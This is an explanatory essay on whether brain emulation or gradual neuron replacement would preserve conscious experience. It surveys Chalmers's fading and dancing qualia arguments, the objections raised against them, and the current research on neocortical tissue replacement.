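# Verifying that brain emulation or gradual neuron replacement preserves conscious experience

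## Emulation, replacement and the claim to be tested

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technique for running a particular person's brain as a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings as well as the person's outward behaviour. Gradual replacement would swap the parts of a living brain for artificial ones, step by step, while the person continued to function. Writers on the subject call the result of either procedure an "upload" once no biological brain remains. Nobody has made a human upload. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found complete synapse-level wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly.

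An upload might behave and speak exactly as the person did, but whether it would also have experience is a separate question. A system has experience, or consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is for a person with a headache and presumably is not for a stone. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experiences, such as the redness of red, qualia. The dispute over uploading is about whether qualia would survive the loss of the biological brain, and whether any test could show that they had.

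### A patient who reports no change

Suppose a stroke has destroyed part of a patient's neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles perception, movement and decision-making. Over several years, surgeons graft new tissue into the damaged area in stages. Movement slowly returns to the patient's hand. After each operation, the surgeons ask whether anything else feels different. The patient always says that nothing has changed, and that colours, sounds and pains are the same as before.

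No surgeon can yet replace a brain piece by piece, but a US government programme is working towards the grafts this would require. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue, or FRONT, in July 2025, according to the US health department's press release *ARPA-H Launches Program to Restore Brain Function and Return Patients to Independence* (HHS, 2025). ARPA-H's award notice, *Beyond Supportive Therapy*, gives strokes of the motor cortex as the starting point. The programme's manager, the biologist Jean Hébert, has a larger aim. In a 2023 talk on defeating ageing, *Progressive brain tissue replacement*, he estimated that six to ten operations over twenty years could renew the entire brain. In each operation, surgeons would slowly silence a patch of old cortex, from a single point outwards, so that its functions had time to move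 elsewhere. They would then replace the silent tissue with young tissue.

Hébert bases his view that the self would survive on cases of slow-growing benign brain tumours. In some patients, language moved to another part of the cortex as the tumour spread. When surgeons eventually removed the tumour, leaving a large hole, the patients still spoke normally and, in Hébert's words, "didn't notice a difference".

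These cases are good evidence that the cortex can reorganise without disrupting a person's speech. They are weaker evidence about grafts, because the patients' own neurons took over the work. Rusty Gage, a neural-transplant pioneer at the Salk Institute, says in MIT Technology Review's *This researcher wants to replace your brain, little by little* that transplanted fetal tissue can mature in an adult brain, but that nobody has shown that a large piece of it replaces the function of the area it fills. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) describes some progress since then, in mice that researchers engineered to lack almost all of their cerebral cortex. Human tissue transplanted into these mice grew to fill the space and formed working connections with the brain and spinal cord.

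There is even less evidence about experience itself. According to ARPA-H's *FRONT*, the programme will measure how well grafted tissue integrates with its surroundings, whether it has the normal layers, and how much function returns. These measures suit a stroke treatment, but none of them measures experience, so the patient's report would be the only evidence about it. A patient who says that nothing has changed can still understand the question, consult memory and reach a judgement. If the patient said that colours looked washed out, the surgeons would learn that something had gone wrong. But the patient would also say that nothing had changed if experience had altered in a way that the patient could not detect. Few people would worry about that possibility while the grafts consist of living human neurons, but it is much harder to dismiss when the new parts are silicon.

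### Gradual replacement and scan-and-copy

Most discussion concerns two procedures. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) calls them gradual in-place replacement and destructive scan-and-copy.

The best-known description of gradual replacement is by the roboticist Hans Moravec. His *After Life* (1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children*, describes a patient who lies awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with sensors on the exposed brain. The sensors map the top few millimetres of tissue and record its signals, and the surgeon writes a program that models the layer. A screen shows any mismatch between the program's output and the tissue's, and the surgeon tunes the program until the match is nearly perfect. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the layer's own output and feed the program's output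 to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button until satisfied, and then the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the layer beneath, until the skull is empty. *Mind Uploading* (2014), by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes a finer-grained variant in which each of many tiny devices attaches to one neuron, learns its behaviour and connections, and then replaces it. The processing might move by radio to an outside computer, so gradual replacement can end with a program and no brain, as scan-and-copy does.

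Scan-and-copy starts with recordings of the living brain's activity. In the remaining steps, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe them, technicians destroy the brain by fixing it chemically and cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, then image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice and people correct its errors. Modellers then build a network with the same wiring, adjust it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and connect it to a robotic or simulated body. Electron microscopy shows the wiring well but reveals little about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, so modellers have to get that information from other measurements or infer it.

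The procedures differ in the evidence they allow. In gradual replacement, the person can be questioned throughout, and in Moravec's version the patient can return to the original tissue until the surgeon removes it. In destructive scan-and-copy, investigators can question the person beforehand and the upload afterwards, but nobody in between. Chalmers also describes a nondestructive scan, which would leave the original alive for comparison with the upload, but no existing imaging method could perform one.

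### Copying outputs and copying mechanisms

A computer model of a person can be a simulation or an emulation, terms that Zanichelli and colleagues take from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but may produce them differently. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics.

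Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will probably make up a plausible answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

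The full definition of emulation requires the dynamics to match only "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A model that reproduced the firing of every neuron but left out most of the chemistry inside the cells would still be an emulation at the level of neurons. If experience depends on something below the chosen level, a model could fully meet the definition and still leave out what experience depends on. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly exclude consciousness from their survey, so calling a model an "emulation" in their sense doesn't imply that it is or isn't conscious.

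*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends the position that a conscious system must realise the right organisation in its own physical dynamics. The system need not copy the brain's biology, but it is not enough that someone can describe it as running the right computation. An emulation normally runs as software, so on this account someone would have to examine the machine as well as the program.

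### Organisation and material

Much of the disagreement about uploads is about whether experience depends on how a system is organised or on what it is made of, usually called its substrate. Functional organisation is the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) says that specifying a functional organisation means giving the number of parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on earlier states and on inputs. For example, a staircase light has two switches and a lamp, each with two states, and the lamp is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. It would normally be built from copper wire, but the same organisation could be built from pipes and valves.

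A system's organisation can be described at many levels of detail. At a coarse level, a brain is two interacting hemispheres, and many mindless things also have two interacting parts. Chalmers therefore specifies a level fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which for the brain is probably the level of neurons. A functional duplicate of a system has the same organisation at that level and is in the corresponding state at the time. The second condition excludes a sleeping twin. One example of a duplicate is a silicon system with a chip for each of a person's neurons, where every chip has the same connections as the neuron and responds to its inputs as the neuron would. If the brain's non-neuronal cells play a relevant role, they need chips too. Chalmers grants that a computer might be unable to run such a duplicate, if neurons do something that no computation can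 reproduce.

Functionalism is the view that the right functional organisation is enough for experience. A functionalist who locates that organisation in the network of neurons would say that a silicon duplicate of a person with a headache also has a headache. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is the more specific claim that functional duplicates of a conscious system have exactly the same experiences as the original.

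Biological naturalism is the view that experience depends on properties of living or neural tissue that a computation need not share. On this view, a simulated headache may involve no pain, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. The position owes much to Searle, who argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that no program is sufficient for thinking by itself, and that an artificial thinker would need causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. His argument concerned intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, and it does not rule out artificial brains made of suitable material. The "biological theorists" whom Chalmers describes hold a stricter view, that no nonbiological system can be conscious.

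### Three claims about preserved experience

"The procedure preserves experience" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may be no help with the others.

The most basic claim is that the upload has some experience. People who doubt this for functional duplicates think that absent qualia are possible, meaning that a system could complain of a headache and take aspirin while feeling nothing. No instrument, or "consciousness meter" as Chalmers calls it, detects experience directly, so the case for the claim has to be indirect. It needs a well-supported theory of which physical properties are sufficient for experience, and measurements showing that the upload has those properties. Engineers could in principle supply the measurements, but researchers still disagree about the theory.

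A stronger claim is that the upload has the same kind of experience as the original. This would be false if the upload had inverted qualia, so that red things looked to it the way blue things used to look, even though it could sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones as reliably as ever. The difference could also be subtler. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, compares uploading to transferring a 35mm film to a digital format and suggests that an upload would probably have experience with a different "texture". Colour discrimination tests would detect the loss of a distinction between two shades, but they would miss a systematic swap, which leaves every discrimination intact. To support this claim, a project would need reason to think that particular physical or functional states fix particular qualities of experience, and would then need to show that the upload matches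 the original at that level of detail.

The remaining claim is that the experience belongs to the same person. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has the same kind of experiences as he does, but if someone kills Chalmers, the twin's survival does not bring him back. No measurement of the upload alone could establish identity, because two uploads from one scan would give identical readings. The relevant evidence would include the upload's history and whether the original still exists, and interpreting it requires a theory of what makes someone the same person over time. Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, contrasts "body identity", on which a person is a particular body, with "pattern identity", on which a person is the process going on in that body. The same facts about an upload would support opposite conclusions under these two views.

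In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Someone who loses colour vision after an injury is the same person with a different kind of experience. A nondestructive scan might produce an upload whose experience was just like the original's, even though the original was in the next room and was plainly someone else. The only claim that both of the others require is that there is some experience.

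### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

People judge one another to be conscious largely from behaviour, and this is generally accepted as reasonable. But the inference also relies on other people having brains like one's own. Replacement changes the brain, using parts that engineers have selected because they preserve behaviour. If the parts work as specified, the patient will say that nothing has changed, whether or not their experience has. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, made the same point about survival, noting that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, remain enthusiastic.

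Moravec's button is open to the same objection. If the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the original tissue, the patient's report cannot change when the button is pressed. The button could catch an error that the surgeon's screen missed, but it is only a second check on the signals. Memory does not provide independent evidence either. Özkural points out that an upload would replay its old memories in its new medium, so it would have no record of how things used to feel.

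A serious reply, which Özkural attributes to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, is that a functional duplicate would claim to be conscious and we have no reason to suppose it is lying. The sceptic can answer that the duplicate might be sincerely mistaken, or that its words might come from processes that involve no experience. However, this answer implies that a rational and attentive subject could be wrong about something as obvious as a throbbing headache. Chalmers's argument for organisational invariance relies on how implausible such a mistake would be. Chalmers also predicts that most people would stop doubting once they had friends with partly replaced brains who behaved normally. He is probably right, but this is a prediction about what people would believe, and it doesn't establish that the friends would be conscious.

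Behaviour is still useful for rejecting bad replacements. An upload that cannot recognise the original person's sister, or that describes a childhood the person never had, has failed, whichever theory of consciousness is correct.

### Origins of the replacement idea

The idea of replacing neurons one by one entered the debate as a response to Searle's 1980 article. In *The 'causal power' of machines*, a commentary in the same journal, Pylyshyn (1980) imagined chips replacing brain cells while the person went on talking as before. Cuda (1985) used a similar series of replacements to argue against "neural chauvinism", the view that only neurons can support a mind. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described the replacement as a surgical procedure and concluded that the patient's mind would survive intact. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described an outcome in which experience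 shrinks to nothing while behaviour stays the same. Chalmers (1995) used the scenario in a systematic argument that functional duplicates must share the original's experiences.

The gradual replacement argument is still in use. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as a challenge to theories on which the mind is not purely physical. On this argument, replacing one neuron with a functionally identical chip makes a negligible difference, so experience stays the same. Surgeons repeat the step until no neurons remain. Function has survived every step, so the final silicon brain is conscious. In this brief form, the argument assumes that a change too small to affect function is also too small to affect experience, which a biological naturalist has no reason to grant.

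## The argument from replacing neurons one by one

Chalmers wants a reason to believe that a functional duplicate of a conscious person is also conscious, without taking the duplicate's word for it. Intuition had not settled this. Critics of functionalism had imagined the people of China passing signals to one another as neurons do, and found it absurd that the nation as a whole would feel anything. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to experience, and yet they do. To make progress, he supposes that some duplicate lacks experience and works out what else a person who believes this has to accept.

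### The fading qualia argument

The duplicate in the argument is Robot, which has a silicon chip for each of Chalmers's neurons. The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose that Robot, a functional duplicate of a conscious person, has no experience.
2. If Robot is possible, so is a series of systems that starts with the person and ends with Robot. Each system has one neuron fewer and one chip more than the system before it, and every one is a functional duplicate of the person.
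3. The person has rich experience and Robot has none. So either a single replacement takes experience from rich to absent, or experience fades over many replacements.
4. A sudden loss of this kind is very implausible.
5. Gradual fading is also very implausible, because some system in the middle would be conscious and rational and yet wrong about nearly everything it was experiencing.
6. It is therefore very implausible that Robot has no experience.

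Chalmers calls the two possibilities in step 3 "suddenly disappearing qualia" and "fading qualia".

The first chip in the series replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other devices convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. Once a neighbouring neuron has been replaced too, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only at its edges. The argument doesn't require anyone to perform this surgery, because the series is only a way of reasoning about Robot. If the reasoning is sound, it applies equally to a duplicate built from a brain scan.

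### Could experience vanish all at once?

Chalmers imagines the series beginning while he is at a basketball game, among shouting fans and bright red and yellow uniforms, with a throbbing headache. If the loss is sudden, one system in the series has all of these experiences and the next has none. An experimenter could then switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron and its chip back and forth. Any point for the loss, such as 50 or 25 percent neural tissue, would be arbitrary. Someone could also run the series within a single neuron, so that replacing a few molecules would end all experience. Chalmers thinks such a sudden loss would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any known to physicists.

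But gradual causes can have abrupt effects. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, gives the example of a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre at a time. At some point the rope fails and the vase smashes. Chalmers anticipates cases like this in a footnote, saying that the quantity in question still passes through intermediate values. The vase does pass through every height as it falls, but no number of cut fibres leaves it at rest halfway to the floor.

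Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a mathematical version of the idea by Sebastián and Martínez. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵, where L tracks the number of active neurons. If L is at least −1/4, H can settle at a positive value, which satisfies H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2. Because this threshold is negative, L has to be on a scale that includes negative numbers. At L = −1/4, vividness settles at about 0.71. If L drops any lower, vividness falls to zero.

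Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation, and that H still changes continuously over time on its way to zero. The first objection is good, since nobody has measured anything like H. But the equation shows that smooth laws can produce a threshold, so continuity alone cannot support step 4. Step 4 has to rely on how odd it would be for any one neuron to matter so much when a chip is doing the same job.

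### Joe at the basketball game

Joe is a system about halfway along the series, whose experience has supposedly faded a good deal without disappearing. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe sees tepid pink, and his experience lacks many of the differences between shades. Where Chalmers hears the crowd roar and has a headache, Joe experiences a distant rumble and a mild twinge. But Joe is a functional duplicate of Chalmers, so he still exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If judgement depends only on functional organisation, he also sincerely judges that his experience is vivid, and he could not discover his mistake by paying closer attention.

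Experience often fades in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, but the person's functioning changes too. A drowsy person does not believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog experiences colour less richly than most people do, and it is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe, however, can still tell apart every shade that Chalmers can.

Step 5 relies on the principle that rational, attentive conscious beings can generally form accurate judgements about their own experience. Chalmers treats this as an empirical regularity. He allows exceptions for people whose belief-forming processes are impaired, such as patients who deny that they are blind, but he says Joe's processes work as well as his own.

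The series resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand at a time seems to show that a single grain is still a heap. Chalmers denies that his argument works the same way. The heap puzzle depends on ignoring in-between cases, whereas he accepts that there could be in-between cases of consciousness and gives a separate reason for thinking that nobody could be in Joe's position.

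### What the conclusion covers

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He grants that Joe is logically possible but argues that the laws of nature probably do not allow such a person. He compares the thought experiment to Schrödinger's cat, which did not refute any interpretation of quantum mechanics but showed what supporters of each had to accept. An opponent of organisational invariance can still accept that Joe could exist, or that consciousness could vanish suddenly, but this makes the position harder to defend than it first seemed.

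Chalmers's argument also applies if someone replaces the neurons with tiny people who pass the same signals, and then has fewer and fewer of them do all the work, keeping written records of each component's state. Chalmers accepts that the resulting system would be conscious, though he does not think the last worker would have the system's experiences. Readers who find it incredible that such a system would be conscious may prefer to reject one of the argument's steps.

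The conclusion is also conditional. As Mogensen points out, organisational invariance implies only that if a nonbiological functional duplicate is possible, it has the same experiences as the original. A philosopher who denies that silicon could duplicate a brain's organisation can still accept the argument. The argument also does not show that experience would be preserved by chips that only roughly reproduce the neurons they replace, because a patient with such chips would not be a functional duplicate.

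### Searle's patient who cannot speak up

In Searle's story, a patient's experience shrinks to nothing while their behaviour stays the same. The patient doesn't make Joe's strange mistake, because they know what is happening. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees, the patient wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind." But the patient hears their own voice say, outside their control, that there is a red object in front of them.

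Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could underlie the new belief. Unless beliefs are independent of the brain, a new belief that one is going blind must correspond to some change in processing. The remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done without the surgery, when they supported thoughts such as "Nice basketball game". The chips cannot be the source of the horror either, since Searle would hardly say that silicon supports beliefs that the original neurons did not. Searle also considered a patient whom the implants slowly paralyse, but that patient is not a functional duplicate, so the case has no bearing on the principle.

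The reply is convincing against anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on what the brain does, but it also removes a possible source of evidence. In Searle's story, the patient knows that the operation is going wrong, and a better test might let the patient report it. If Chalmers is right about beliefs, a patient whose experience was fading would have no hidden knowledge of it for a test to uncover.

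### Whether Joe's introspection works

Step 5 depends on Joe being in good working order. The philosopher Ned Block, who holds a biological theory of consciousness, argued in 2023 that he is not. As Mogensen reports the objection, the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are misfiring completely, and it is natural to call that a pathology. Chalmers says there is no pathology, because Joe is a functional duplicate of a healthy person. Block replies that this begs the question by assuming that health depends only on functional organisation.

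Block is right that Chalmers cannot settle the matter by definition. Chalmers could drop the word "pathology" and say only that Joe processes information just as a healthy person does. That is true by stipulation, but Chalmers would then need a reason to think that healthy processing guarantees accurate introspection even when the material has changed. Mogensen thinks someone may find a way to repair the argument, because Joe's case seems intuitively bizarre whether or not we call it pathological.

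Schwitzgebel (2022), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, objects that the argument has an "audience problem". It is meant for people who are unsure whether silicon can support experience. They do not trust Robot's claim to be conscious, or they would need no argument, yet the argument requires them to trust Joe, who may differ from Robot in only part of his brain. Chalmers gives them no reason to extend their trust in the original person forwards along the series rather than their distrust of Robot backwards. Some philosophers think introspection is accurate by nature. On their view, an unconscious Robot would not be introspecting at all, so the doubter can ask whether Joe is introspecting.

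Schwitzgebel's 2024 post of the same title adds an explanation of how Joe could be wrong. Suppose that a module in the brain checks for experiences of red by sending a query to the visual areas and judging from the signals that come back. If surgeons have replaced the visual areas with perfect chips, the module will receive the same signals as before, and so reach the same judgment, whether or not there is any experience of red. Schwitzgebel admits that this oversimplifies introspection, but the same problem would arise for a more realistic process, because the chips by design send the rest of the brain whatever the neurons would have sent.

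Chalmers's best defence is that Joe is conscious and Robot, by supposition, isn't. He says that it may be reasonable for a system to be badly misguided when "all is dark inside", since nobody is there to be wrong. His principle about introspection applies only to conscious beings. But everyone who has supplied evidence for the principle had a brain made of living neurons, and Schwitzgebel's cartoon shows why the regularity might fail when that changes. For a reader who is undecided about silicon, this objection makes the argument much weaker. It doesn't show that silicon can't be conscious, and Schwitzgebel is not opposed to the argument's conclusion. He thinks that many kinds of behaviourally sophisticated aliens probably exist, and that it would be suspiciously lucky if humans were among the few made of the right material for consciousness.

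### Less experience of the same kind

Chalmers and Searle both assume that if experience fades, its character changes. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests that the amount of experience might decrease while its character stays the same. He argues that two identical brains in pain contain twice as much pain as one, even though the pain feels the same in both, and that the amount of experience need not be a whole number.

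Bostrom's main example is a computer with unreliable parts. He assumes that a suitable program would be conscious if it ran on an ordinary computer. In the first case, each component gives the correct output only 99 percent of the time, but on one lucky run every output is correct. The later cases are also lucky runs, but on machines with less and less reliable components, until the outputs are completely random and match the program's only by chance. The first machine runs the program, but the last only mimics it. There is no reason for one part of the experience to disappear before another, and a sharp cut-off would be arbitrary. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience declines smoothly, so a machine partway through the sequence might produce, say, 0.85 of a stream of experience.

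If the same thing happened to Joe, he would see the uniforms in full, bright red, but there would be less of this experience. He would describe its character accurately, so he would not be making the mistake that is implausible according to step 5. Bostrom says that a pain reduced from 1 unit to 0.3 units feels exactly the same, but there is less of it in the same sense that there is less pain when one person suffers instead of two.

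Mogensen objects that Bostrom needs to say what happens at the end of the series. If every reduction keeps the character of the experience, Robot is conscious. If the character survives until the last replacement and then disappears, the loss is sudden. Bostrom could answer that the final step goes from a minute quantity of experience to none, which is a small change by his measure. A more serious gap is that his fractional quantities of experience come from unreliable parts, while Chalmers's chips are exactly as reliable as the neurons they replace. Bostrom describes how experience could fade unnoticed but gives no reason to think that silicon would make it fade. He accepts this limit and says that organisational invariance may still be plausible on other grounds.

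### Mogensen's series from X1 to Xn

Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden loss and fading without supposing that Joe is wrong about his experience. The reply is for people who think consciousness is a kind of activity in neural tissue, just as water is liquid H₂O rather than any clear, drinkable liquid. It assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity is holistic. Mogensen considers both assumptions plausible but controversial.

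The systems run from X1, the original person, through X2 and so on to Xn, which is Robot. E is X1's exact experience of the basketball game, and N is the brain-wide pattern of neural activity that, on this theory, is identical to E. Replacing neurons with perfect chips changes only the material. The overall pattern of activity stays the same, so N does not become the pattern for a dimmer experience. But as the chips accumulate, it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is still a pattern of *brain* activity.

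Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anybody else.

An example with made-up numbers helps show how this avoids Chalmers's dilemma. Suppose there are 101 systems, each with one percentage point less neural tissue than the one before, from 100 percent in X1 to none in X101. Suppose also that the word "brain" is vague, so that any minimum from 31 to 70 percent neural tissue is an acceptable requirement for being a brain. On a "supervaluationist" theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable minimum, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise.

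X31, with 70 percent neural tissue, then definitely has N and so definitely has E, while X71, with 30 percent, definitely does not have E. X51 has 50 percent, which satisfies 20 of the 40 acceptable minimums, so it is indeterminate whether X51 has E. Since X51 definitely has no other pattern of brain activity that could be a different experience, it is also indeterminate whether X51 has any experience.

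There is no definite sudden loss in this series. "X51 has E and X52 does not" is true only if the minimum is exactly 50 percent, so it isn't true outright, and neither is the equivalent claim about any other neighbouring pair. There are no fading qualia either, because no system definitely has a pale or muffled experience. X51 may wrongly insist that it is definitely conscious. But anyone who denies organisational invariance already accepts that Robot makes this kind of mistake, and Chalmers's principle concerns conscious subjects, which X51 isn't definitely one of. Nobody has uncontroversial examples of borderline consciousness to generalise from.

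Wherever one draws the line, two neighbouring systems fall on either side of it, so a supervaluationist has to accept the awkward claim that there is a last system with E, even though no particular system is the last one. Epistemicists, who hold another theory of vagueness, go further and say that there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. Mogensen therefore also uses an analogy to defend sudden loss. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes do not get any paler. Eventually there is no sentence left, and the bright socks are gone all at once. If an experience is like the writing, and the scene it presents is like the socks, the experience could degrade while the scene stayed vivid to the end. People who introspect mostly notice the scene, so Joe's failure to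 notice the degradation would be unsurprising.

The second assumption matters if surgeons start by replacing all the neurons that encode vision. If each part of experience depended on its own patch of tissue, Joe would then hear the crowd and feel his headache while seeing nothing, and he would not notice, which is the kind of error Chalmers finds implausible. Mogensen therefore needs holism, the view that a patch of activity is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern. On this view Joe cannot lose vision alone. His whole experience is present or absent, or it is indeterminate which. People with damage to the visual cortex can still lose sight alone because their remaining neurons form a complete pattern with no visual information in it, whereas Joe's chips still supply that information.

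Chalmers is in a poor position to reject holism, since he has defended a version of it himself. Some scientific theories do reject it. Victor Lamme's theory, for example, holds that local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. But such activity might not be available for report, so theories like his give a separate reason to doubt that healthy people always know what they are experiencing. Mogensen allows that there may be a position between these options. Chalmers could also deny that consciousness has borderline cases, and his intuition is that it has none. But what counts as brain activity is plainly vague, so insisting that consciousness has sharp boundaries comes close to assuming that the biological theory is false.

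Mogensen's reply is the most complete of these because it grants Chalmers's assumption about introspection and still reaches a different conclusion. It shows that a biological theorist can hold a consistent view of the whole series, but not that the view is true. The view also has the strange implication that if enough of a patient's visual system were silicon, it might become indeterminate whether the patient felt pain or heard anything, even though surgeons had not touched the tissue for either. There would be no early stage of dimness or muffled sound for a more sensitive test to detect.

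### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has experience of some kind. Robot might see blue where the original person sees red. The systems in between would then have intermediate colours, and none of them would be badly mistaken, because every distinction they reported would be real. Chalmers therefore uses a second argument, the dancing qualia argument, to show that duplicates have the *same* experiences.

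Chalmers supposes that he sees red when he looks at an apple, and that his silicon duplicate sees blue. He then imagines replacing his brain with silicon in ten steps of 10 percent. Nobody could get from red to blue in ten changes each too small to notice, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. For simplicity, Chalmers assumes this is the first step and calls the resulting system Bill. Bill differs from Chalmers only in one small silicon circuit, and Bill sees blue.

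Now surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup to the neural circuit that does the same job, with a switch that determines which of the two affects the rest of his brain. With the neural circuit in control, Chalmers sees red. When the experimenter flips the switch, Chalmers becomes physically almost identical to Bill, so he should see blue. If the experimenter flips it repeatedly, red and blue will "dance" before his eyes. But the two circuits have the same effects on the rest of his brain, so he will not react or even lose his train of thought. An apple in front of him will change from red to blue and back, and he will not notice. Chalmers finds this much harder to accept than Joe's case, because the change is large and immediate, and he is looking straight at the apple when it happens.

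Chalmers adds that if unnoticed changes like this were possible, they might be happening all the time. The molecules in a person's neurons change constantly while the neurons keep their functions, and he sees no principled reason why silicon should alter experience when ordinary molecular changes do not. A biological naturalist can reply that neurons with new molecules are still living neurons, and that living tissue is what matters for consciousness.

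Chalmers lists several gaps in the argument. It does not exclude a shift so slight that a few unnoticeable steps could produce it, or a change at the edge of vision where the subject is not attending. It doesn't directly cover duplicates that run much faster or slower than a brain, because their circuits would not work properly in a normal one. The switch also cannot replace too much of the brain at once. Replacing half might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Chalmers thinks that 20 or 25 percent might be safe, and that a much smaller circuit would be enough if colour experience depends mainly on one small area.

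### Changing experience and experiencing change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, accept Chalmers's background assumptions but argue that his conclusion does not follow. They call the whole system of brain and body CarboBob when the neural visual cortex is connected, and SiliBob when the silicon cortex is connected. When the switch flips, CarboBob's experience of red gives way to SiliBob's experience of blue. This is a change of experience, but Chalmers's argument needs somebody to have an experience of change, and they say that he moves from one to the other without noticing the difference. They suspect that he is picturing an inner viewer in the rest of the brain who watches the colours that each cortex sends.

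Van Heuveln and colleagues then argue that SiliBob would not experience a change. To notice one, SiliBob would have to compare the present blue with a memory of red. But people seem to recall what they have seen by reactivating some of the machinery they used to see it, and in SiliBob that machinery is silicon, so SiliBob will remember the apple as blue. They also imagine destroying Bob's whole brain at each flip and instantly creating a copy in the other material. A new silicon brain would be in the same state whether or not a carbon brain had come before it, so it would have no trace of the earlier red experience and would not be surprised to see blue.

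The argument about memory is strong. On this argument, SiliBob is mistaken about what he experienced a moment ago, which is easier to accept than a mistake about the colour now in front of him. Özkural's point that an upload would replay old memories in its new medium applies here within a single head. Chalmers could still reply that most of Bob's brain keeps working without interruption, and many people will find it natural to say that one attentive person has gone from experiencing red to experiencing blue without knowing it. Van Heuveln and colleagues don't rely on how many persons there are, because philosophers who disagree about whether function or material makes an individual will count differently.

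Schwitzgebel applies his doubts about introspection to this argument too. If a device between a person and a red tree turned the red light green, the person would naturally judge the tree to be green, however good their eyesight. The switch is similar because it gives the introspecting part of the brain the same signals whichever circuit is in control.

Aides raises a different possibility. If brains are partly random, the two circuits may drift into slightly different states, and rapid switching between them could produce a combined signal that neither would produce alone. The subject might then notice something odd, but they would be responding to a mismatch between signals, so their report would not show that qualia had changed.

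In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, even against duplicates with no experience at all. Mogensen notes that by 2010 Chalmers regarded the fading qualia argument as the stronger one. The change matters for uploading because only the dancing qualia argument supports the claim that a duplicate has the same kind of experience as the original.

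Chalmers says that, in principle, surgeons could install the switch in his own head and he could report what happened. He expects that he would report a constant red and become even more convinced that functional organisation determines qualia. But his report would be no better as evidence than that of Moravec's patient with the button, because the duplicate circuits guarantee that he would give it even if his qualia were dancing. Chalmers also says there is no point in performing the experiment because "we know what the result will be", namely that the subject will report that nothing changed.

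## Functionalist and biological accounts of what must be preserved

Chalmers's arguments concern chips that do everything a neuron does, so anyone who tried to build one would have to decide what "everything" includes. Some philosophers would say that even a successful chip lacked something experience needs. What a project should measure depends on which philosophers are right.

### How fine a description functionalists need

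Functionalists agree that a brain's organisation has to survive, but disagree about how finely to describe it. The coarsest serious proposal is global neuronal workspace theory. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, summarise it as the view that information becomes conscious when the activity representing it crosses a threshold and spreads across a wide network, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Speech, memory and planning can then use the information. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the theory's leading advocate, Stanislas Dehaene, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make a self-driving car conscious.

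If workspace theory is right, a project would need to show that information still spreads through an upload in this way, but would not need to copy any particular neuron. This would only support the claim that the upload has some experience, since two systems with workspaces could have different experiences. To argue that an upload has the *same* kind of experience as the original person, a functionalist needs a more detailed description, such as Chalmers's, which is detailed enough to determine everything the person is disposed to do.

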